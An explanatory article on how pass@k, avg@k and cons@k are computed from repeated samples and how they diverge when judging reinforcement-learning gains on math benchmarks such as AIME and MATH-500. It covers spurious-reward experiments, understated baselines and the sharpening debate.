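# Reading pass@k, avg@k and cons@k together when judging reinforcement-learning gains on math benchmarks

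## How one set of sampled answers yields three scores

Pass@k, avg@k and cons@k are three scores for a language model that has answered the same problem k times. Avg@k is the share of the answers that are right. Cons@k (for "consensus") depends on whether the most frequent answer is right, and pass@k on whether any answer is right. Researchers often compute all three from a single batch of answers to a math benchmark to judge whether reinforcement learning has made a model better at reasoning. Reinforcement learning often changes the three scores by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions. Researchers disagree about which change counts as a gain in reasoning, and some of the confusion comes from using the same name for different calculations.

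### Why a model's answers vary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so the model should give the same answer every time. Under sampling, the software draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Lowering a setting called the temperature favors the most probable tokens even more strongly, and raising it gives unlikely ones a better chance. A single different token early in a solution can lead to a different method and final answer. One complete answer drawn this way is called a sample.

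Greedy decoding works badly for models that write long solutions. DeepSeek, the company behind the reasoning model R1, reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that such models repeated themselves more under greedy decoding, and that their scores varied significantly from one saved version of a model to the next. The company therefore sampled at a temperature of 0.6, with 64 samples per problem on the AIME benchmark and 16 on MATH.

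AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it. Each year has two exams of 15 problems. *Heimdall* (2025), a paper on checking solutions, combines AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 into a 60-question test. On one year's 30 problems, each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points.

MATH is a larger collection. *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (2023) describes its problems as coming from high school competitions, with solutions written by people. OpenAI researchers created the MATH-500 subset for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training set and kept the other 500, chosen uniformly at random, for evaluation. R1 averaged 97.3% on MATH-500 and 79.8% on AIME 2024, so MATH-500 leaves strong models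 little room to improve.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) got its name in *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models used a second model to estimate how good an answer was. RLVR replaces that model with an automatic check, which for math means comparing the final answer with the known one. To train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, DeepSeek drew 16 samples per question and compared each sample's reward with the average for that question. Training then made samples with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The model's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking its most frequent answer raised the figure to 86.7%. In such comparisons, "base model" and "trained model" mean the same model before and after a given round of reinforcement learning.

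### The three scores on one problem and on a benchmark

Take one problem, draw n samples, and let c be the number that are correct. Behind these counts lies the per-problem success rate p, the probability that one sample solves the problem. Nobody can observe p directly, but c/n is an estimate of it. When n equals k, the scores for the problem are:

- avg@k = c/k
- pass@k = 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise
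- cons@k = 1 if the most frequent final answer is the correct one, and 0 otherwise

The score for a benchmark of m problems is the plain mean of the m per-problem scores, so every problem has the same weight.

*Evaluation*, a page of instructions for NVIDIA's NeMo-Skills software, gives an example. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered each of the 1,319 grade-school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark four times. Of all its answers, 80.44% were right. The most frequent answer was right on 88.40% of the problems, and at least one answer was right on 93.63%. The highest and lowest of these scores are about 13 points apart, though all three come from the same answers.

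Suppose a problem's correct answer is 204, and eight samples end in 204, 204, 204, 96, 96, 17, 150 and 381. Three of the eight are right, so avg@8 is 3/8, or 0.375. At least one is right, so pass@8 is 1. The most common answer is 204, with three votes to two for 96, so cons@8 is also 1. But 204 has fewer than half of the votes, so cons@8 would be 0 under a stricter rule that requires more than half.

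### Estimating pass@k from more than k samples

Pass@k comes from research on writing code, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Kulal and colleagues computed it in 2019 in the direct way: draw k samples per problem and count the problems with at least one success. The result is noisy, because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, drew more samples than they needed (200 per problem, for values of k up to 100). They then averaged over every way of picking k of them:

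pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. If c of the n samples are correct, there are C(n, k) possible sets of k samples, and C(n−c, k) of them contain only wrong answers. The ratio C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) is therefore the chance that a random set of k samples contains no correct answer, and one minus the ratio is the chance that it contains at least one. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every set contains a correct answer and the estimate is 1. With the eight samples above and k = 2, there are 28 possible pairs, of which 10 consist of two wrong answers, so pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or about 0.643.

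The pass@k estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value, 1 − (1−p)^k, where p is the probability that a single sample is correct. The samples are independent, so any k of the n are as good as k fresh ones, and all k are wrong with probability (1−p)^k. Averaging over subsets of k samples therefore gives the same expected value as using a single subset, but the result varies less.

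One shortcut is to substitute c/n for p and compute 1 − (1−c/n)^k. For the eight samples this gives 1 − (5/8)², or 0.609, which is too low because the formula assumes sampling with replacement and so can count the same wrong sample twice. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k, and that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. Since the error shrinks as n grows, a lab using the shortcut could raise its pass@k just by drawing more samples.

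Instead of using the formula, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, picked k samples at random from a pool of 32, did so ten times and averaged the results, which approximates the same quantity. The evaluation toolkit AISBench includes the formula but allows only n = k, according to its *Accuracy Evaluation Scenarios*. There is then only one possible set of k samples, so the formula gives the plain yes-or-no score, which is noisy because the batch is small.

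The best sampling temperature can depend on the score. For one Codex model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which can raise pass@k because only one sample has to be correct. If a lab computes every score from one batch sampled at a single temperature, that temperature may suit some scores better than others.

### Consensus, and what counts as a majority

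Cons@k started as a way to get better answers from a model. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) replaced one greedy answer with many sampled ones. Their method, self-consistency, discards the reasoning in each sample, keeps the final answer, and returns the answer that occurs most often. With 40 samples per problem, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even quite different ones, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do.

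Unlike pass@k, the vote doesn't require knowing the right answer. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k samples. But the vote does require final answers that a program can match with one another. This is easy on AIME, where the answers are whole numbers. On MATH, one sample may end in 1/2 and another in 0.5, so *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* groups mathematically equivalent answers before counting.

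Wang and colleagues call their procedure a majority vote, but their formula picks the answer with the most votes (a plurality), whether or not it has more than half. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same rule, and most papers follow it. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that the consensus answer does not need half the votes.

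Some evaluation software uses a strict majority instead. AISBench counts a problem toward cons@k only if more than k/2 samples are correct. The majority-voting function in Scorio, a software library for scoring repeated answers, applies the same test. These tools would give the eight-sample problem a 0 where most papers would give it a 1. A strict-majority cons@k can never be higher than a plurality cons@k on the same samples, because an answer with more than half the votes always has the most votes.

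The strict-majority score can be far lower than the plurality score. A strict majority depends only on how many samples are correct, while a plurality also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 samples, eight of them correct, from which nine are drawn at random for a vote. If the 12 wrong samples all agree with one another, the correct answer wins the plurality 20.5% of the time. If they are all different, it wins 97.8% of the time. A strict-majority rule would give 20.5% in both cases. A lab that stored only a right-or-wrong mark for each sample can therefore compute avg@k, pass@k and the strict-majority score, but generally not the plurality score.

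Plurality voting also needs a rule for ties. When the correct answer is one of t answers tied for first place, Gui and colleagues award 1/t of a point, which is what a random pick among them would earn on average. Zhang and colleagues take the numerically smallest of the tied answers and acknowledge that this can favor small numbers on AIME. The software behind *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, takes whichever tied answer appeared first. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) discusses two other options, recording no consensus and drawing extra samples until the tie breaks.

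Ties become very rare as the number of votes grows, but they still occur at ordinary sample counts. In public data from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Zhang and colleagues found ties in 7.5% of the 50-sample votes on AIME problems, or about two problems in a set of 30. *Selecting or Solving?* reports that switching between tie-breaking rules that ignore the correct answer changed a majority-vote comparison by up to 1.23 points, and it declines to rank results closer together than that.

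The cons@k score also depends on how the vote treats samples with no final answer. Labs limit the length of each sample (to 32,768 tokens in DeepSeek's evaluation of R1), and a sample truncated before it gives an answer counts as wrong. A plurality vote, however, may leave out samples with no answer. If one of three samples is correct and the other two have no answer, the correct answer then wins by one vote to none, and cons@3 is 1. Under a strict-majority rule, the same samples give a cons@3 of 0. Their avg@3 is 1/3 under either rule.

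### The several meanings of "pass@1"

Researchers use the name pass@1 for at least three procedures. The simplest is to draw one sample per problem and report the share that are correct. On a benchmark as small as AIME, the score depends heavily on luck. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists repeated AIME 2024 runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Single runs scored from 60.0% to 80.0%, and the average over 64 runs was 71.8%.

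Many reports average correctness over several samples per problem and still call the result "pass@1". The "pass@1" in *DeepSeek-R1* is the mean correctness of k samples, or avg@k. The name is defensible, since the Codex formula for pass@k reduces to c/n, the fraction of samples that are correct, when k = 1. But a reader who sees only "pass@1" in a table cannot tell whether it is based on one sample per problem or 64.

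Pass@1 can also mean the score from a single greedy answer. Ouyang and colleagues report 27.6% on AIME 2024 for a trained 32-billion-parameter model, averaged over 32 sampled runs. The base model's 3.3% in the same table comes from greedy decoding and corresponds to one solved problem out of 30. The difference between the two scores combines the effects of training and decoding method, and a reader could easily attribute all of it to reinforcement learning.

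Some reports use more explicit names, such as NVIDIA's "pass@1[avg-of-4]", which it lists next to "majority@4" and "pass@4", or the Avg@32 and Pass@32 in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Avg@k is also called mean@k, and cons@k is also called maj@k. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's Minerva models, uses an older form, maj1@k.

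### What happens as k grows

Avg@k has an expected value of p for every k, so drawing more samples only makes the estimate steadier.

Pass@k rises with k on every problem that the model solves sometimes but not always. If each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, the expected score is 1% with one sample, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. On a benchmark, pass@k therefore climbs toward the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving, however small.

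As the number of samples grows, cons@k moves toward 1 on problems where the modal answer, the final answer to which the model gives the highest probability, is correct, and toward 0 on problems where it is wrong. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves this by bounding the chance that another answer gets at least as many votes as the modal answer. The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, at a rate that depends on the square of the modal answer's lead in probability over the runner-up. By that bound, a lead of one percentage point can take 100 times as many samples to show up reliably in the vote as a lead of ten points. If r answers tie for the highest probability and the correct one is among them, its chance of winning tends to 1/r, as *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes.

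The strict-majority version tends to 1 only where p is above one half. If the correct answer to a problem has probability 0.375 and the next most likely answer has probability 0.25, the score tends to 1 under plurality and to 0 under strict majority.

The eight samples from earlier have exactly these proportions and show the same tendencies on a smaller scale. The table averages each score over every subset of k samples, with ties split evenly in the plurality column. The Codex formula is based on the same procedure, and Gui and colleagues found an efficient way to compute this average exactly for plurality votes.

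| k | avg@k | pass@k | cons@k (plurality) | cons@k (strict majority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.643 | 0.375 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.821 | 0.446 | 0.286 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.929 | 0.554 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 0.375 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With one sample, all the scores are equal. A second sample doesn't change the plurality score, because two samples either agree or tie. The strict-majority score rises and falls as it approaches 0, because an even k requires a larger share of the votes, such as three out of four compared with two out of three.

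On a whole benchmark, cons@k levels off at the share of problems for which the model's most likely answer is correct, usually long before pass@k stops rising. In the Minerva experiments, voting reached 97% of its large-k accuracy with 64 samples on MATH and 16 on GSM8K, while pass@k continued to improve. Cons@k can also fall as k grows. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that voting accuracy did not change steadily in one direction, and which attributed this to a mixture of easy and hard problems. The benchmark score can rise while the correct answer quickly wins the vote on easy problems, then slip as wrong answers that are only slightly more likely than the correct one gradually win more votes on hard problems.

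On the same k samples, pass@k is never below avg@k or cons@k. If no sample is correct, all three are 0. If at least one is correct, pass@k is 1, the highest possible score. Because this ordering holds for every problem, it also holds for the average over problems. It can fail when the values of k differ. In the table, for example, pass@2 is 0.643 and cons@8 is 1.

Either avg@k or cons@k can be the higher score. AISBench gives an example in which three samples produce three different answers, one of them correct, so avg@3 is 0.333 and cons@3 is 0. That gap depends on the strict-majority rule, because an evaluator that splits ties would also give a cons@3 of 0.333. The eight-sample problem provides a better example, without a tie, if four of its five wrong answers are changed to agree. Avg@8 is still 0.375 and pass@8 is still 1, but the correct answer, 204, now loses the vote by three to four,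 and cons@8 drops from 1 to 0. Training that only shifted scattered wrong answers to the same wrong answer could cause the same drop without changing average accuracy.

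## The case for average accuracy

Most people who ask a language model a math problem ask once and read one answer. Avg@k estimates how often that answer is right. Researchers who treat avg@k as the main measure of a reinforcement-learning gain argue that it comes closest to what users receive. Pass@8 counts a problem as solved if any of eight answers is correct, but a user without an answer key can't tell which one that is. A vote among eight samples takes about eight times as much compute as one answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports R1-Zero's headline gain on AIME 2024 as an average and presents the higher score from voting as a further improvement.

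RLVR training also optimizes average accuracy. A correct sample earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the expected reward for a sample is the success rate p. This objective doesn't include pass@k or cons@k. Raising the expected reward raises average accuracy on the training problems, and avg@k on a benchmark shows how far the improvement carries over to other problems.

Actual training departs from the objective a little. DeepSeek added a second, equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), divides each sample's reward difference by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)), so a problem the model solves 10% of the time counts about 1.7 times as much as one it solves half the time. *Checking the Checkers*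 (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on faulty answer checkers, cites an idealized analysis in which GRPO raises the model's probability of success above the reference model's. The survey notes that this result holds for any 0/1 reward, so GRPO also reinforces wrong answers that the checker accepts.

Finally, avg@k uses every sample. If training takes a problem from one correct answer in eight to seven in eight, avg@8 rises from 0.125 to 0.875, while pass@8 is 1 both times. Cons@8 changes only when the correct answer becomes, or stops being, the most common one. Using every sample also makes avg@k comparatively steady at small sample counts. Robert and Qader (2026) look for avg@k over several samples and random seeds, with a confidence interval, in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of methods that train a model on feedback from a better-informed copy of itself.

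### What a 50% average can hide

Suppose Model A always solves half of a benchmark's problems and never solves the other half, while Model B solves each problem half the time. Both have an expected avg@8 of 50%.

Model A's eight samples on a problem are either all correct or all wrong, so its pass@8 and cons@8 are also 50%. Model B gets all eight wrong with probability (1/2)^8, or 1/256, so its expected pass@8 is 255/256.

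Model B's cons@8 depends on how often its wrong answers match. If they never match, two correct samples are enough to win the vote. A single correct sample ties with seven wrong ones and earns 1/8 of a point when ties split evenly, so the expected score is 247/256 + (8/256 × 1/8), or 248/256. If the wrong answers to a problem are always identical, the correct answer and the wrong one are equally likely to win, and the expected score is 50%. A strict-majority rule requires at least five correct samples out of eight, which has a probability of 93/256.

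| Score (k = 8) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| avg@8 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@8 | 50% | 99.6% |
| cons@8, plurality, wrong answers all different | 50% | 96.9% |
| cons@8, plurality, wrong answers all the same | 50% | 50% |
| cons@8, strict majority | 50% | 36.3% |

Gains in average accuracy are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose further training teaches Model A to solve half of the problems it used to fail, and raises Model B's success rate on every problem from 50% to 75%. Both averages rise by 25 points. Model A's pass@8 also rises by 25 points, but Model B's rises by less than half a point because it was already above 99.5%. This difference matters a great deal to someone asking whether training taught the model to solve new problems, though it may not matter to someone who needs a single answer to a typical problem.

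### Higher scores without better reasoning

A sample can fail for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. The model may reach the token limit before it answers, or give the right answer in a form the checker can't parse. Training that fixes either problem raises avg@k.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from, on math and physics problems. Where the starting model often ran out of tokens, changes in how often the models finished accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Where the starting model had enough tokens, the gain came from greater reliability, and the trained models rarely solved problems that the starting model had failed in all eight tries.

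Answer checking can matter almost as much. According to Gupta and Joshi, how the final answer is extracted can by itself shift a MATH score by up to 10 points. They also describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. A model that learns to write answers in the form a strict checker accepts will score higher without solving any new problems.

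A worked example in the prompt can produce some of the same improvement without any training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter math model. Adding one example raised the untrained model's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%, and its average over six benchmarks from 22.4% to 37.4%. Reinforcement learning on the same example did better. The paper concludes that much of the training gain came from fixing the format, but some of it was hard to get any other way.

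The first few words of an answer can also have a large effect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that certain openings, which it calls token cues, explain a large portion of the gains from reinforcement learning on base models and in several cases match them. None of the openings it tried worked for Llama-3.1-8B. The experiments cover only training applied directly to a base model, so they don't show what longer training pipelines add.

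### Training on random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the gain depends on the reward in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times, varying what earned a reward across runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Change on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct final answer | +29.1 |
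| The untrained model's most frequent answer among 64 samples | +27.1 |
| A most frequent answer that was wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

A researcher who saw only the result for random rewards might have concluded that they were an effective new training method. The gains from random and wrong rewards were smaller on other tests. On AIME 2024, scored by avg@8, correct rewards added 15.3 points, while random and wrong rewards added 10.2 each. On AIME 2025, which contains questions written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

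Random and wrong rewards nearly always failed on models outside the Qwen family. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with these rewards, and OLMo2 models made significant gains only with correct ones. Shao and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test training methods on several model families.

"Spurious Rewards" argues that training amplified a habit the Qwen math models already had. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, though the model could not run it and had to predict the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random or wrong rewards, more than 90% of answers contained code. Forcing the untrained model to start its answers by saying it would use Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo2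 models, which had no such useful habit.

It is less clear how random rewards can amplify anything, since they push each sample up or down with equal chance and the pushes should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops rewarding further changes once a token's probability has moved too far from its earlier value. With their limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to be clipped, which is impossible, while a token at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. Likely tokens therefore have more room to grow. When the team turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, though some runs still improved by chance.

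Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two actions with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted toward whichever action the starting model was more likely to choose, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not. Likewise, according to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the model's choices are and does not draw on useful information in the reward.

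Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation, that the Qwen models had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen models, both rates were 0%. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards brought steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The result fits memorization well, but long arithmetic differs from competition math in other ways, and a habit that helps on one may not help on the other.

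Later work suggests that the effect may not be limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the string, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes the result of random-reward training to the combination of the starting model and the information in the prompt. In a February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues wrote that the random-reward gains on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements."

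### Understated baselines

A gain is the difference between two scores, so an error in the starting score distorts it as much as an error in the final one. In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, an essay on seven widely shared papers about reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards* and the paper on training with one example. Most of the seven reported a score for the untrained model well below the figure in Qwen's official releases or in standardized evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model's score was lower than the starting model's score when properly measured. The essay lists several ways to fix a low starting score without training: a correct answer format, better answer extraction, the recommended temperature, the same token limit, and a few examples in the prompt.

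*Spurious Rewards* reports a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500, while the essay cites a standardized result of 64.3%. Two other papers put the same model at 63.6% and 64.8%. With 64.3% as the starting score, the gain from correct rewards would shrink from 29.1 points to 14.2, the gain from random rewards from 21.4 to 6.5, and the format reward would have made the model about one point worse.

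A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay pointed out that this subtraction mixes two evaluation setups. A better setup might add 15 points to the trained models too, leaving the gains as large as before. Chandak and colleagues agreed that all the models should ideally be tested the same way, but said that as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. The commenter concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were wrong.

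In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues tried several prompts on the untrained model. Its MATH-500 score ranged from 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt to 68.8% with a passage of Latin placeholder text. They also trained the model under each prompt, and runs that began at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% ended at similar scores. The size of the reported gain therefore depended heavily on the prompt, because a better one mostly raised the starting score and left less for training to add. Wu and colleagues found something similar with Qwen's chat template, the standard text wrapped around a user's message. The template substantially lowered the base model's score, and much of the apparent gain from training came from the model adapting to it.

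### Why defenders keep the average

Defenders of avg@k reply that these faults lie in the baselines and controls and that switching to another score would not remove them. Under all three scores, a memorized answer counts as correct and an unreadable one does not.

Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 10% of samples, but the checker can parse only 79% of its answers, roughly the rate for Qwen2.5-Math-7B under its default prompt. If parsing is independent of correctness, the expected share of samples marked correct falls from 10% to 7.9%. Avg@8 then drops by about 2 points, while pass@8 drops by almost 9, from 57.0% to 48.2%. On a problem that the model gets right half the time, avg@8 drops by 10.5 points and pass@8 by less than 2. Plurality voting may suffer less in both cases, since it can ignore unreadable answers. The defenders are right that formatting affects every score, but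 the effects are unequal, and pass@k with many samples can hide a formatting problem on easy questions.

Some of the average gain remains under better controls. A run with random rewards can serve as a placebo, and correct rewards raised accuracy by 7.7 points more than random rewards on MATH-500 and 5.1 points more on AIME 2024. Correct rewards also kept improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B when Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, whereas the format reward stopped helping. Robert and Qader recommend further checks, including using equal computing budgets, comparing older and newer benchmarks, and repeating the experiment outside the Qwen family. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also calls for equal budgets, as well as control of random seeds and clean test data.

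These checks can confirm that an average really rose, but they can't distinguish Model A from Model B, because both averages are correct. Robert and Qader therefore also track pass@k, which can reveal a loss of variety in a model's solutions that the average doesn't show.

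## The case for pass@k as a measure of what a model can solve

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its samples, and reinforcement learning raises that to 50%. With eight samples, the original model's expected pass@8 is 7.7%, so it will most likely fail every time, and training will seem to have taught it to solve a new problem. With 1,024 samples, the original model is almost certain to succeed at least once, so the same training looks like a gain in reliability.

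Researchers who favor pass@k at large k want to tell these two kinds of gain apart. If training lets the model solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead even when both models get hundreds of tries. If training only makes solutions the model could already produce more likely, the lead should disappear as k grows.

### More votes for answers the model already had

DeepSeek reported an early result of this kind in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO. The company fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on worked solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

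To find out why, the researchers sampled both versions at a temperature of 0.7 and compared their Maj@K (another name for cons@k) and Pass@K on the two benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved Maj@K but not Pass@K. They concluded that training seemed to promote correct answers already among the model's likely ones, without improving its "fundamental capabilities."

The experiment covered one fine-tuned model, and its rewards came from a second model that estimated answer quality, so it was not RLVR in the strict sense. The researchers thought that only Maj@K improved possibly because they had reused questions from the fine-tuning stage and used a simple method to sample answers.

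### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues tested the idea on many more models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025). They treat a problem as within a model's reach if any of k samples solves it, but they do not present pass@k as a measure of practical usefulness. They argue that majority voting can miss a problem the model can solve, because the correct answer may lose the vote.

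The math experiments compared four pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, with versions that the SimpleRLZoo project had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, rewarding only correct answers. They also included two trained models with strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The six benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC23 (from another American competition), Olympiad and Minerva, which includes many physics problems. The largest k was 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC23 and 128 on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva. On Olympiad it was 128 for Qwen and 1,024 for Llama.

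At k = 1, the trained models were ahead. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models passed them on every benchmark. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024, but the base models overtook them too at larger k. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the crossing point there is uncertain.

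Both versions of each model got the same prompt, with no worked examples. The lack of examples probably lowered the base models' scores at k = 1, since they often gave badly formatted answers without them, but it can't explain why the base models did better at large k.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, keeping another 821 for testing, and followed its scores over time. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in percent.

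| GRPO training steps | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

By the end of training, pass@1 on the held-out problems had almost tripled, while pass@256 had dropped by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Most of that drop came late. At 150 steps, pass@256 was slightly below the base model's score on the held-out problems and slightly above it on MATH-500.

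The team's comparison of six training algorithms was similarly mixed. All six trained models beat the base model's pass@256 on MATH-500, by between 0.2 and 1.2 points, and three matched or narrowly beat it on the held-out problems. These figures support the claim that training added few newly solvable problems, but give weaker support to the claim that it consistently reduces the number of problems a model can solve, at least in shorter runs.

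### Training as sharpening

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and does not give it fundamentally new ways to reason. Other researchers often call this sharpening. One piece of evidence is a list of the AIME 2024 problems that each version of Qwen2.5-7B solved at least once. The base model solved 23 of the 30, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

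The team also measured perplexity, which indicates how improbable a text is under a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means the model is fairly likely to produce such text. For each of two AIME problems, the researchers collected 16 solutions from the base model and 16 from the trained one. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions fell in the lower part of the range for its own solutions, so it was already fairly likely to write them. This result fits the sharpening view well, but two problems are a small sample.

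Low variety in their output may also explain the trained models' results. Training usually makes a model's output less random, and a model that keeps repeating itself gains little from extra samples. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained lower than the base model's. They concluded that reduced randomness explains only part of the gap.

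Pass@k at large k can also rise. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from solutions written by the much larger R1, and its pass@k curve was well above that of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that learning from a stronger model can add new reasoning patterns, while reinforcement learning uses only the model's own samples.

The way GRPO works suggests why this could be a limit. If the model solves a training problem once in 1,000 samples, a group of 16 samples will contain no correct answer 98.4% of the time. Every reward in such a group is zero, so no sample scores above the group's average and the model learns nothing from it. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, rely on this reasoning when they use a model's pass@k before training to estimate how much reinforcement learning can improve it.

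Ni and colleagues, several of whom work in the same Tsinghua University laboratory as Yue, studied diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order. Restricting the models to left-to-right order raised pass@k at large k. With 1,024 samples, one model solved 21.3% of the problems in a coding benchmark only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in free order. The researchers then trained that model left to right with ordinary GRPO and reached 89.1% on GSM8K, which compared favorably with the results of more complicated training methods. Pass@k was a useful guide here, though the result doesn't show that pass@k sets a hard ceiling on what a model can solve after training.

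### What guessing is worth on AIME

The main objection to pass@k is that a correct final answer doesn't prove that the model solved the problem. AIME is especially exposed to this objection. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform random guess is right with probability 1/1,000. The chance that k independent guesses include the right answer is

1 − (999/1000)^k

For k = 1,024, (999/1000)^1024 is about 0.359, so the expected pass@1024 is about 64.1%. A program that did no mathematics would get credit for about 19 of the 30 problems on one year's AIME. Its expected avg@1024 would be 0.1%. Its expected cons@1024, with ties split evenly, would also be 0.1%, because every number is equally likely to win the vote.

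| k | Expected pass@k from uniform guessing |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 64 | 6.2% |
| 128 | 12.0% |
| 256 | 22.6% |
| 1,024 | 64.1% |

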